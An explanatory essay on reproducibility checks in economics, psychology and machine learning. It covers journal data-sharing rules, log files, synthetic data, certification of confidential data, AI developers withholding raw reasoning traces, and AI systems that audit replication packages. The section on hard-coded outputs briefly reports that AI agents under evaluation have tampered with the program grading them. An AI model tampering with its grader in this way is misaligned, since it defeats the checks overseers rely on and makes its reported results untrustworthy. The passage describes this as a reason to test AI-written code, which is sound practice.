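An audit after publication can still get files repaired. When researchers with papers in the April 2019 issue of *Psychological Science* learned of the audit by Crüwell and colleagues, several groups added missing material to their archives, and the journal rewrote its form. But these researchers had already published, so they had less to lose than they would have had before acceptance.

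Delay also makes faults harder to repair and to judge. In the test of 25 articles with badges, three sets of authors did not respond, and in some other cases even the authors could not recover the published numbers. A correction also can't undo decisions people have already based on the article. This would be a more serious problem with an AI system that screens job applicants, because a rejected applicant may gain nothing from a notice issued a year later.

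## What happens when the artifact cannot be made public?

When data must stay private, an independent person can sometimes still get access under strict conditions to check the results. Substitutes that anyone can read, such as log files and artificial data, are easier to provide but are weaker evidence. Lack of access to data played a part in 88% of the failed reproductions under the *Management Science* policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also restrict access, giving ordinary customers at most summaries of their models' reasoning traces.

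### Good reasons and loose exceptions

Privacy law can contradict a rule on sharing. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) cites a Dutch universities' code of conduct that required researchers to keep raw data for at least five years and let other scientists consult the data on request. Data protection law requires the same researchers to share as little identifiable data as possible. Contracts often restrict sharing too. Subscribers to Compustat, a commercial database on companies, can analyse its data but not repost them, and a firm may give researchers its sales records only under a non-disclosure agreement.

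These obstacles affect some kinds of research much more than others. In the *Management Science* study, Fišar and colleagues found that reviewers could reproduce 98% of articles based on laboratory or online experiments, all of which included their data. For empirical studies that used neither experiments nor surveys, the rate was 55%.

A business journal that accepted only shareable data would have to reject valuable research, so it needs exceptions. But an exception that covers too much can make the rule ineffective. Management Science's *Code and Data Disclosure Policy* (2019), revised in April 2026, allows authors to propose an "alternative disclosure plan" for confidential business data, sensitive data about people, and unique datasets that took a lot of time or money to compile. The last category would cover almost anything an AI company might want to withhold. The editor may weigh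 the benefit of disclosure against the loss of an important paper. If a paper has such a plan, the published article includes a note saying so.

The AEA has a narrower exception. Authors must explain the constraint when they submit, and the Data Editor may verify it. They must still publish all their code, document where the data came from, keep the data for at least five years and help people who want to replicate the work. The AEA generally does not accept an offer to supply data "upon request" if the authors would decide who gets the data. That seems wise, since authors who make such offers rarely send the files.

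### Log files

If the tax office bars the economist in the wage study from sharing workers' records, the economist can still deposit the script and its log, a text file in which statistical software records the commands it runs and their output. A reader can then see how many workers' records the script used and whether it printed 0.077.

The data editor at *Management Science* began encouraging authors to supply logs when they could not share their data. Of the articles that reviewers could not verify, 52% came with logs for all results and another 24% with logs for some. Reviewers judged 60% of the unverifiable articles to be consistent with their logs, including 84% of those with complete logs and 66% of those with partial logs.

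If these articles counted as reproduced, the journal's overall rate would rise from 67.5% to about 85%. Fišar and colleagues are right to keep them separate. If the log matches the article, the author probably didn't copy a number wrongly, and the code probably ran at least once. But the log is the author's own record, so the reader can't tell whether the deposited script produced it, whether anyone edited it afterwards, or whether the data were genuine. Suppose the economist deleted workers who weakened the result by hand before running the script. The log would still match the article, and only someone with the tax office's original file could discover the deletion.

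### Derived and synthetic data

Authors can also publish data derived from the confidential records. *Management Science* suggests adding noise or multiplying variables by a hidden factor. It cites a dataset of computer orders whose authors rescaled each product's weekly demand to total 1 over its lifetime, then rounded the figures so that nobody could reconstruct the originals. A checker could use these data to test claims about how demand rises and falls, but not about how many computers the company sold.

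Some studies need to share only summary statistics. One hospital study included patient arrival rates, bed numbers and lengths of stay, which was enough for others to run its model. Researchers can also publish a random subset of the real records, although the estimates will be less precise. In all these cases, the checker can test the calculation from the derived data onwards, but has to trust the author's account of how the derived data were produced from the real data.

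Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the real ones. INFORMS, which publishes *Management Science* and *Operations Research*, allows authors bound by non-disclosure agreements to supply synthetic data so that others can test the code. Such a test would expose a missing file or a bad path in the wage study's package, but it would not confirm the 8% effect, because an economist who built that effect into the artificial records would get 8% back whatever the real workers earned.

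*Management Science* asks for some evidence that synthetic data are a valid surrogate for the original data. *Epistemic Parity* (2022) describes one way to get it, which is to reproduce a published conclusion from the original data and then test whether the same conclusion appears in privacy-protected synthetic data. Someone still needs access to the original data to do this.

### Access for a few people

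A journal can sign an agreement that lets its own staff use the real data. *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality* (Vilhuber, 2023) reports that the AEA's lab signed non-disclosure or data-use agreements for 48 manuscripts in 2021, about one in nine of those it checked. For an article on eBay sales, the authors arranged the contract, and the lab then had its own unrestricted access. Staff with such access can do a full reproduction check, but readers have to take their word for it and may never be able to repeat the check.

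Secure facilities can serve many more people. Approved researchers analyse the data on the facility's computers but cannot take the files away. In October 2021, 1,042 researchers were working on active projects with US Census Bureau data in such centres. France's statistics office, INSEE, set up a similar service called CASD in 2010. INSEE's *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)* describes how users log in remotely after strict identity checks. Researchers with access can repeat the original analysis and try their own.

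Restricted data can be hard to reach even after everyone agrees to grant access. Vilhuber had permission to examine Swedish prison records on a remote server, but only while he was in Europe. He planned to do so on a trip that was cancelled because of the pandemic. He could confirm that outsiders could get access, but he could not run the check.

Restricted data can also become unavailable. The property company Zillow stopped accepting new applications for its housing data in July 2021, after many researchers had published articles based on them. For more than a year, Cornell was unable to sign the forms for a German household survey that Vilhuber had easily obtained as a student. A check at publication is therefore especially valuable for restricted data, because it may be the last one possible.

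Vilhuber argues that confidentiality matters less than whether anyone besides the author can get the data. Authors have a reason to be careful if another person could run the same code on the same records. He hypothesizes that one independent person might be enough, but no study has yet measured how many potential checkers it takes to change authors' behaviour.

### Certification by a third party

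An outside agency can do the check if the journal's staff can't get access. The best-documented example is the partnership between CASD and cascad, the non-profit certification agency. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* sets out the procedure:

1. The researcher sends cascad the article, the code and a README that lists the datasets and software versions.
2. CASD sets up a virtual machine, a separate computing environment, with the code and the confidential data. CASD keeps it apart from the environment used for the original research.
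3. A cascad reviewer, whom the French committee on statistical confidentiality has accredited, carries out a reproduction check. The reviewer has access only during the check.
4. The researcher receives a certificate, and the code and article normally go into a public archive.

Certification should take no more than four weeks. Cascad charges €500, and after a project's first certification, CASD charges another €2,000 for the secure environment. They have completed more than 30 certifications, far fewer than the AEA's lab handles in a year.

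A certificate is much stronger evidence than a log, because someone independent has run the code on the confidential data. But readers must trust the certifying agency, and *The role of third-party verification in research reproducibility* (Pérignon, 2023) explains that researchers can request certification themselves. Unless a journal requires it, researchers with doubtful results can choose not to apply.

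The reviewer also needs exactly the same data as the author. One economist had obtained French customs records directly from the customs agency, and cascad later used the version held at CASD. The two versions differed subtly, so the exercise became a test of whether the findings held up in slightly different data. The article reports the outcome in an appendix.

### What AI developers show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers use their models through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. According to their guides for these customers, all three companies charge for the full reasoning but show at most a summary of it.

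According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns a model's raw reasoning. Recent models return no reasoning text by default, though customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Customers receive the full trace only in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back to continue a conversation. If a customer asks a recent model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, the request may fail.

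OpenAI also withholds the raw text. Customers have to opt in to summaries of it, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, summaries are also off by default.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned full reasoning traces. For the later Claude 4 models, which showed less, Anthropic's October 2025 guide *extended thinking* invited customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact the sales team. This resembled a data-use agreement, except that the company making the claims also decided who could check them.

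An outside evaluator with an ordinary account sees what any other customer sees. Developers can give selected evaluators more access under private agreements, but the customer guides do not set out the terms, so other people cannot tell from the guides how much an evaluator was able to read. Evaluators who use closed models through an API also do not receive the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or other customers' conversations.

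### The case for secrecy and the case against

Anthropic says it shows summaries instead of raw traces to prevent misuse. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reusing encrypted reasoning as safeguards against distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. A competitor could use distillation to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. The case for protecting weights is even stronger, because anyone who obtained them could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not take them back. Conversations can contain medical details or trade secrets, so developers have the same privacy reasons for withholding them as researchers who study people have for withholding their data.

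Critics think the secrecy around traces is excessive. The software developer Armin Ronacher argues that companies have made traces sound exotic when they "really are just text". He points to gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, whose output format shows the reasoning plainly. The engineer Sean Goedecke complains that customers need OpenAI's newer, more complicated API to preserve reasoning during a conversation because OpenAI keeps that reasoning secret. Summaries can also disappear without much warning. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user reports that they vanished from OpenAI's coding tool in July 2026, although the paid API still provided them.

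Ronacher's point does not address the worry about distillation, since plain text is what a competitor would want to train on. But the developers' reasons mostly concern what competitors or malicious users might do with the traces, so they are much weaker reasons for refusing an accredited checker who reads the traces on a secure computer and takes nothing away. Each additional person with access still adds some risk of a leak, which matters most for weights.

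### Journal substitutes for withheld AI records

Each type of withheld record has a rough equivalent in the journals' experience.

| Withheld record | Nearest journal substitute | What a checker could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning traces | Certification by a third party | Whether the published summary matches the trace |
| Model weights | Secure facility | Whether the model gets the reported test scores |
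| User conversations | De-identified sample, or secure access to the originals | Whether the reported statistics follow from the records |
| Agent logs with business secrets | Data-use agreement with the checker | Whether the logged actions match the developer's claim |

The summaries that developers already provide are most like derived data. They may help a customer find out why a request went wrong, but without the original trace nobody outside the company can tell what a summary left out. A certifier could compare the two for a sample of requests. (Whether the trace itself reflects what determined the answer is a separate problem.)

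For weights, the certifier would have to confirm that the model in the secure facility was the version behind the published claim, or the French customs problem would recur. For conversations, Vilhuber's advice on confidential data seems useful. He recommends giving researchers only as many records as their analysis needs, since each additional record reduces privacy. A random sample of conversations would often be enough to check a percentage.

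The encrypted traces could also help. A customer who stored one when the model answered would have a copy that the developer could not later replace. If a dispute arose, the developer could decrypt it in front of a certifier. None of the three companies offers this service in its guides. It would work only if the developer kept the means to decrypt old traces.

In the wage study, a certifier can get the original file from the tax office, which has no stake in whether training raises wages. This safeguard would be hard to reproduce for AI, because the developer usually holds the records and also makes the claim. A certifier who accepts whatever files the developer provides could reproduce every number and still miss the test runs that the developer left out.

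## Does passing a check show that the result is right?

A wrong result can pass a reproduction check, because code that contains a mistake repeats it every time it runs. In a project covering 110 articles from leading journals, over 85% of the results were reproducible, yet about a quarter of the articles contained coding errors more serious than a broken path or a missing package. Outsiders found those errors because they could read the code, which is a good reason to keep requiring authors to share it.

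### A wrong answer that reproduces perfectly

Suppose the economist in the wage study now drops unusable records with a line of code instead of deleting them by hand. The tax office gives every record a code, and the article says the economist dropped those with code 2. The example compares average hourly wages to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Code | Meaning | Trained workers | Untrained workers |
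|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary record | 800, averaging €20 | 800, averaging €20 |
| 1 | Worked for part of the year | 200, averaging €20 | 200, averaging €20 |
| 2 | Office counted a training grant as pay | 200, averaging €28 | None |

Without the code 2 records, both groups average €20, so the training had no effect. But the economist types the wrong number:

```r
workers <- filter(workers, code != 1)
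```

This line keeps every row whose code is not 1, so it drops the part-year workers and keeps the trainees whose grants inflate their pay. The trained group now averages €21.60, and the script prints an effect of 8% on any computer.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Completeness check | Passes, because every file is there |
| Reproduction check | Passes, because the script prints 8% again |
| Reading the script alongside the article and the tax office's list of codes | Finds the mistake |
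| Writing new code from the article's description and the original data | Gives 0%, which exposes the mistake |
| Trying other reasonable analyses | Depends on which ones |

A robustness test that drops both code 1 and code 2 gives 0%, but one that keeps every record gives about 7%, which seems to confirm the effect. New data might not expose the error either, because the same script could produce the same false effect on another year's records.

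A comment explaining the line's purpose would make the mistake easier to spot. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) points out that code shows what an analyst did but not why any statement about the data might be true. If the economist had added the comment "drop records that count the grant as pay", a reader could have seen that the line does something else.

Authors easily miss mistakes of this kind. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank, who had to estimate the effect of an invented teaching programme on test scores. The data files used 99 for a missing score, as noted in the documentation. Anyone who left the 99s in found a significant effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, positive or negative depending on the file, when the true effect was roughly zero.

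Only 7.8% of applicants who could run a basic regression noticed the problem when their first wrong answer was the positive effect they had been led to expect. Ferman and Finamor estimate that an unexpected negative result made people almost 20% more likely to notice, but that is a rise of only 1.4 percentage points and is borderline significant (p = 0.051). The estimate also uses a comparison they had not planned in advance, and the planned one on its own was inconclusive. The low detection rate is better supported, although researchers who spend months on their own data should do better than applicants taking a test.

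Correct code can also give a wrong answer if the data are faulty. In 2024, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in *Nature* that climate change would make the world economy 19% smaller by mid-century than it would otherwise be. According to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised*, outside economists found errors in the data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 that disproportionately influenced the results. The revised estimate, which also reflects changes to the method, was 17%. The researchers retracted the paper because the journal considered the changes too large for a correction, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Re-running the original analysis on the original data would have produced 19% again.

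### What teams found in 110 articles

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., *Nature*, April 2026), which examined 79 economics and 31 political science articles from 2022 and 2023. All 12 journals that published them required authors to share data and code, and nine had someone run the code before publication.

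Most teams formed at "replication games", one-day events where researchers from the same field work together. About three weeks beforehand, each team received a shortlist of around five articles and chose one. Other teams came through the organisers' editorial board. The articles are therefore not a random sample, and they over-represent work with public data. But only 3.6% of teams said they chose an article because they doubted its main results, while about 45% mentioned its methods.

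The teams could fully reproduce over 85% of the results they examined, using the raw data where authors had supplied them and the processed data otherwise. They fixed file paths and installed missing packages, and did not count these problems as failures. In the remaining cases, files were missing, or the code stopped or gave different numbers. Brodeur and colleagues say the rate may be an upper bound, since most journals in these fields have weaker rules.

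The teams then varied the analyses, for example by adding control variables or removing outliers. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The rate was 64% when teams changed the sample and 45% when they changed how the outcome was measured. The median reanalysis gave an effect 99% as large as the published one. There were only three articles in which every significant result lost its significance.

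More experienced teams found less robustness. Six groups of analysts tested this relationship independently, and about 86% of their estimates pointed that way, though only half of those were statistically significant. In the survey, teams that picked an article because it looked weak tended to be less experienced, so the choice of articles probably doesn't explain the pattern. Brodeur and colleagues think experienced researchers are better at spotting fragile results. If so, the overall rate would have been below 72% had every team been as skilled as the experienced ones.

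A separate project found similar agreement on conclusions but much less on exact results. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result to within 0.05 standard deviations.

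Lack of robustness doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because several analyses may be reasonable. Coding errors are more clear-cut, and Brodeur's teams found them in 26 of the 110 articles, not counting trivial problems such as missing packages. The most common involved control variables (10 articles) and the choice of sample or observations (8). In the worst cases, the analysis included a very large number of duplicate observations or mislabelled who received the treatment for many or all observations.

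Brodeur, Mikola and Cook's 2024 working paper, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, gives the figure of "about 25%" in its abstract. The *Nature* version gives it in the main text rather than the abstract, with the count of 26 in the methods section. Some of the errors made no difference to the conclusions, so neither figure means that a quarter of the conclusions are wrong. But the teams probably missed some errors, especially where authors had not supplied the raw data or the code that cleans them.

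### Do open files help people find errors?

Peng (2015), a biostatistician, argues that critics could find errors in two famous studies because the analyses were reproducible. One was an economics study of government debt and growth that politicians used to justify austerity. Its authors had left out several countries through a spreadsheet mistake and had weighted the data unusually. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) adds that correcting these problems substantially weakened the result.

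Peng's other example, a cancer study by Potti and colleagues, supports the argument less directly. The study claimed that patterns of gene activity could guide treatment. The statisticians Baggerly and Coombes found many errors, but they had to reconstruct the methods first. So people can sometimes find errors without a proper package, though it takes far more work.

The 110-article project gives the argument broader support. The teams noticed duplicated observations and a mislabelled treatment because they had the data and code. Referees rarely see either, so they would have had little chance of noticing these errors. The teams are unlikely to have misunderstood the code, because authors had a chance to reply and by the end none disputed that the coding errors existed, although some disagreed about how much they mattered.

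It is less clear whether a mandate prevents errors. *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong* (Leek and Peng, 2015) argues that reproducibility helps people find flawed analyses faster but does not stop people from doing them, so it recommends better training and better-tested methods as prevention.

Authors may check their work more carefully if they expect strangers to read it, but *Reproducible Research* (2020) concludes that evidence of this effect "is lacking". It also notes that authors have to recognise an error before they can fix it. Potti's team knew about many of the problems but dismissed them as "differences of opinion". Publishing the code might have exposed those problems sooner but probably would not have persuaded the team to fix them.

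The project can't show whether mandates reduce errors, because every journal in it required sharing. Finding out would take a comparison with articles whose authors never expected anyone to see their code. Either way, scripts from authors or AI developers help only if a skilled person reads them.

### Does a passed check give false assurance?

Critics of reproduction checks can point out that passing one is weak evidence that a result is correct, and the data support them. Journals do not look for coding errors or test robustness when they run these checks. Most of the 110 articles had already been through such a check, so the checks very probably missed some of the errors.

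In a more extreme example, Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used AI agents to reanalyse ten articles from a leading management journal, chosen partly because their packages allowed the main result to be reproduced. The agents reproduced all ten results. They then ran many alternative analyses that they judged valid, and the share that supported the published conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%, depending on the article and outcome.

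Five of the ten articles contained explicit reassurances about robustness or a diagnostic test that their own data did not support. One article said the results were similar without a certain subset of the treated groups, but leaving that subset out reduced the estimate to about zero. The percentages should be read with caution because they depend on which analyses the agents considered valid. Repeating the exercise with another company's model produced the same overall verdict for only six of the ten articles.

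A passed check gives false assurance only if readers also believe it means more than it does. The evidence that they do is thin. Brodeur and colleagues asked their participants how the quality of the packages affected their view of the discipline. More than 40% became more optimistic, and about 5% became more negative. Yet the analysts found no clear link between robustness and whether authors had supplied raw data or cleaning code. A full package may therefore raise trust in a result without making the result more robust. But the participants had tested the articles themselves, so their optimism may have been justified, and nobody has measured how ordinary readers interpret a passed check.

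The checks are still worth keeping, because readers would know even less without them. A journal could state exactly what it checked, for example: "We ran the code from the cleaned data and obtained all the tables. We did not review the code for errors." A label on a formal proof could likewise indicate whether anyone had compared the proof with the developer's claim.

### What authors do when they know the check in advance

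Authors who know what a journal will check can prepare for it, honestly or dishonestly. There is good evidence that they tidy their packages, which journals want them to do. The AEA Data Editor's *AEA Replication Package Preparation* provides a checklist that includes having a single main file to run all the code and using paths that work on any computer. Authors can also give the instructions to an AI assistant, which reviews the package and suggests fixes.

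Tidying a package makes it easier to use, but it would not have corrected the wrong code in the wage script. Some authors may spend time fixing file paths that they would otherwise have spent checking the analysis. This is conjecture, and tidying could also plausibly lead authors to check the analysis more, since it means rereading the script.

There is some evidence that authors' more serious bad practices persist under these rules. One is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The published results in the 110 articles bunched just past the threshold for significance, but the results of the reanalyses did not. P-hacking could explain this difference, but so could journals' preference for significant results or the teams' choice of which results to test. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no relationship between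 p-hacking and data and code policies. A script that produces the one successful analysis will pass a reproduction check even if the author tried and discarded twenty others.

Many authors supply only the final step of their analysis, as at *Psychological Science*. Nearly all the packages in the 110-article project contained cleaned data and analysis code, but only about 30% also had the raw data and the code that cleans them. It is hard to tell whether authors do this to avoid scrutiny, since many cannot legally share raw data. If they were mainly hiding weak results, articles without raw data should have been less robust, and the analysts found no clear sign of that. Packages from journals with a data editor were about 26 percentage points more likely to include complete cleaning code. This suggests that checkers get the earlier steps if they ask for them, although those journals may differ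 in other ways.

Machine-learning research has a similar problem. *Position* (2026) describes a method whose basic version was fully reproducible on one public dataset. On another benchmark, whose answers were hidden, the authors reported better results using an extra processing step that was missing from their public code. They may have left it out deliberately or forgotten it.

Authors can also change an article after it has passed the check. In a report template, the AEA Data Editor tells authors who do this to describe the changes in a letter, including any effect on the main estimates. The rule relies on authors to report their own changes, but editors can compare the two versions.

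The crudest trick is to hard-code the output by typing the desired number into the script, so that it prints 8% without calculating anything. The list of coding errors from the 110 articles has no separate category for this, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. Most authors would have little reason to try it, because a false number in a public script is lasting evidence against them. A checker can test for it by deleting half the rows of data and rerunning the script. If it still prints exactly 8%, something is wrong. Anyone checking AI-generated code should do this routinely, because AI agents under evaluation have already tampered with the program that graded them.

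## Can AI systems do the checking?

AI systems can already run most usable replication packages and compare the output with the article, typically in minutes. They also find real mismatches between papers and their code, and experts have rejected few of the findings they rated. It is much less certain how many errors these systems miss, and people still have to decide which flagged problems matter.

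A mandate is of little use if nobody checks the data and code it requires. Until recently, people had to do that checking, and the median reviewer in the *Management Science* project spent four hours on each package. At that rate, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to check the 4,452 packages in the largest AI-run check of economics articles.

### Running the authors' code

Xu and Yang designed their system for political science articles so that the language model does as little as possible. Claude chooses the next step and interprets error messages, while ordinary programs do the statistics. The procedure has four steps:

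1. The system finds the package through the article's PDF, downloads it and repairs faults that would stop the code, such as a path to a folder on the author's computer.
2. It runs all the code and records every regression coefficient (the estimated size of an effect) that comes out.
3. It extracts the coefficients from the article's regression tables, rounds the ones from the code to the same number of decimal places, and looks for exact matches.
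4. If too few match, it makes up to three attempts to fix the problem before giving a verdict.

In a demonstration on an article about vote buying in Colombia, the system matched 31 of 35 coefficients in under four minutes. The other four depended on survey data with restricted access.

Xu and Yang then applied the system to 384 articles from 2010 to 2025, eight per journal per year. They found no package for 109, and another 24 relied on restricted data. Every coefficient in the main regression tables matched for 237 of the remaining 251 (94%), including ten whose code the system had to repair. Articles that went through the whole process took a median of under ten minutes, compared with roughly 19 to 25 hours of student work for the AEA's broader check.

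The system checks less than a person would. It ignores figures, descriptive tables and measures of uncertainty, and it can't handle very long calculations. The system also caused some of the failures itself, because it could not work out which part of the code belonged to which table. People reviewed the failures, but a false pass would be harder to notice. If a script prints hundreds of coefficients, a published 0.08 could match an unrelated 0.08 by chance.

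The estimated share of fully reproducible articles rose from 30% before the three journals adopted their transparency rules to 80% afterwards. Xu and Yang attribute most of the increase to verification, partly because the *American Journal of Political Science*, which has used outside verifiers since 2015, has the highest rate since adopting its rules (84%). But the *Journal of Politics* has a rate of 81%, and it required deposits from 2015 but began verifying packages only around 2021. The difference between the two journals is well within the margin of error. Requiring deposits may have produced much of the increase, as it seems to have done at *Management Science*.

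### What a flagged discrepancy means

The largest check so far, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro 2026), used every available package for articles published since 2000 in the five leading general-interest economics journals. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) A language model tried to repeat the original calculations, compared the results with the published ones, and tested how sensitive the results were to small changes in the data. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the 4,452 articles (78%), counting those in appendices.

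That figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because a discrepancy is any difference between what an article reports and what its package produces. Suppose an AI checker finds three in the wage study. One table has 8.1% where the script prints 8.0%, a note gives the wrong number of workers, and an appendix table comes from an older version of the data. The economist should correct all three, but the main estimate is still about 8%. If the script instead printed 0% for the main estimate, the checker would report only one discrepancy, but the article's conclusion would be unsupported. A conclusion can also be wrong without any discrepancy, as with the wage script that drops the wrong records.

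A failure to reproduce a result may also be due to an error by the checker. Schwartz and colleagues try to reproduce published results partly to test whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly. They are still improving the workflow, and they have finished less of the computing for appendices than for the articles themselves, so the 78% may change.

A smaller exercise suggests that most flags are not serious. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report by *The Economist*, which worked with the verification company Refine. Refine randomly chose 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person then looked over the serious errors. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The other problems concerned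 interpretation or inconsistencies between tables and text. Refine's issues are not the same as the discrepancies that Schwartz and colleagues counted, but most of those discrepancies are probably minor too.

AI can also carry out robustness tests that journals don't attempt. For 1,908 articles, Schwartz and colleagues tested how the estimates change when a single unit is removed from the data. In 963 articles, about half, a reported estimate changed by more than 100%. This doesn't mean that half of the articles are unreliable, because an estimate close to zero can double without becoming important, and an article may report dozens of estimates that its conclusion doesn't depend on.

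### Comparing papers with their code

Running a paper's code can show whether it produces the published numbers. Someone has to read the code to find out whether it does what the paper describes, and few reviewers have time for that.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built a tool for this purpose, called AuditOwl, and tried it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI agent compares each paper's claims with its code and notes where they differ. A second, adversarial pass tries to remove false findings. Each finding cites specific places in the paper and the code, and for about half of them the agent also writes a small test that a person can run.

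AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers, but it located the code behind every traced result in only eight. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or differences between the method in the paper and in the code, but some were technical bugs or serious methodological problems.

The 8% figure comes from a strict test, since a paper fails if the code for even one table is missing. The figure could also be too low, because the tool may have overlooked code that was there. Even so, the gap between 87% and 8% is too wide for such errors to explain much of it.

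Major machine-learning conferences have authors fill in a reproducibility checklist, but Iversen and colleagues note that hardly anyone tests the answers. An author who has released some code can truthfully say so, but readers still can't tell whether it includes the code for the main table. *Psychological Science* had the same problem when it awarded badges based on a form. An automated audit could make a checklist more useful by testing each answer while the authors can still correct it.

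Eleven machine-learning researchers rated a sample of 120 AuditOwl findings, covering 30 papers. They judged about two findings (1.7%) incorrect and another ten trivial, for a combined 10%. That is a low rate of false alarms for a tool that reads unfamiliar code, and low enough for an editor to send the findings to authors without checking each one first.

*Beyond the Text* (2026), which tests a system for auditing papers written by AI agents, finds that running a paper's experiments leads to sounder verdicts than reasoning about its text, because a model that only reads may rely on incomplete or invented evidence. The system counts a claim as supported only if the results match it, so a claim whose code won't run gets the same verdict as one whose results contradict it. This is a reasonable default if the developer has to prove the claim, but it would be unfair to treat every unsupported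 verdict as evidence of an error.

At one machine-learning conference, AI agents have already run authors' code as part of the official process. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 74 figures and 59 tables, in which one agent checked each result and another verified the check. Running the commands took 6.34 hours, or about three minutes per result. The organisers left it to people to compare the new plots with the published ones. Ten papers had unresolved problems after the first audit, and their authors could explain or revise the work before a second.

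AI could also make it practical to write new code from an article's description, which is a much more laborious check. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) built a system whose agents receive an article's data and a description of its methods, but never see its code or results. The system then compares the agents' results with the article's cell by cell and tries to trace each difference to its cause. Tracing the cause is essential because a difference may mean that the original code is wrong, that the agent misread the article, or that the article left something out.

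### How many errors do AI checkers miss?

The ratings of AuditOwl measure precision, the share of reported problems that are real. They don't measure recall, the share of real problems that a checker reports. A checker that reports one obvious error per paper and misses ten others could have perfect precision.

The most detailed evidence on recall comes from a project that used AI to write 1,000 economics papers evaluating public policies and then needed a way to check them. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) drew up a classification of research errors called CRED, then tested 80 combinations of models and settings on papers with known errors.

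The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Finding half of the errors also cost about 90 times less than it had a year before.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one, as bad papers often do. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision on a different model, Codex 5.5, with an expert judging the findings, so the recall and precision results come from different checkers. They also found that the models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers a person still needed to review. This is a serious drawback for a regulator, who would want to send only the doubtful cases to human experts.

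Errors that the researchers had already classified may also be easier to find than naturally occurring ones. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that the best recall on SciCoQA, a test based on 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, was 46.7%. The two tests differ in subject and in the models used, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder real errors are to find. Models are improving quickly, so the 46.7% may also be out of date. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a checker will find 99% of the errors in unfamiliar material.

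Older comparisons of AI with people are now mostly of historical interest, because the models in the autumn 2026 audits are much stronger. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), for example, reports an experiment on reproducing social science results with assistants such as ChatGPT. AI's judgement may be improving more slowly than its execution, though. Cowen's excerpt from *The Economist* also cites an experiment on economic theory by Alexis Akira Toda, who found that AI makes it easier to test a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the person who first suspects it.

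When Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on their 1,000 AI-written papers, it found at least one error in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. The exact count depends on the verifier's precision, but even a moderately accurate verifier would not flag this many papers mainly by mistake. The severe-error rate is only loosely comparable to Refine's one in ten, because the two exercises used different methods and definitions.

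Many errors in AI-written code produce no warning. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents wrote code for economic analyses. When the agents could run and revise their own code, the share of correct results rose from 79% to 97%. In every remaining failure, the code ran normally but returned the wrong numbers, so a reproduction check would pass it.

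Regulators could measure a checker's recall themselves by adding known errors to a few genuine records and counting how many it finds. They would have to keep changing the errors, or developers might tune their checkers to find those particular ones.

### Checks that need no language model

Many faults in replication packages are routine enough for a program with fixed rules to find. Metacheck is a free tool of this type, described in The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026). Its reproducibility check looks for missing files, absolute paths, file names that don't match the code, and packages that the code never loads. It also runs the scripts and tests whether they produce the numbers in the manuscript. By default it uses no AI, and it can run on the user's own computer, so an unpublished or confidential paper doesn't have to be sent to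 an outside company.

The blog demonstrates it on two versions of a small classroom experiment. In the good version, the code computes every number and inserts it into the text. The bad version contains deliberate faults, including results typed by hand, a data value that the authors had removed before their analysis without saying so, and a script that stops before the last calculation.

A stranger's script could delete files or send private information over the internet. Metacheck can run each script in a container, a closed environment with no internet connection and no access to the computer's other files. The default time limit is ten minutes per script. Anyone checking code from AI agents would need at least this much protection.

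A tool with fixed rules is in some ways easier to trust than a language model. Anyone can read the rules, and a developer who disputes a result can see which rule produced it. But it can't check whether an analysis makes sense. It would flag the missing "prices.csv" in the wage study but pass the script that drops the wrong records.

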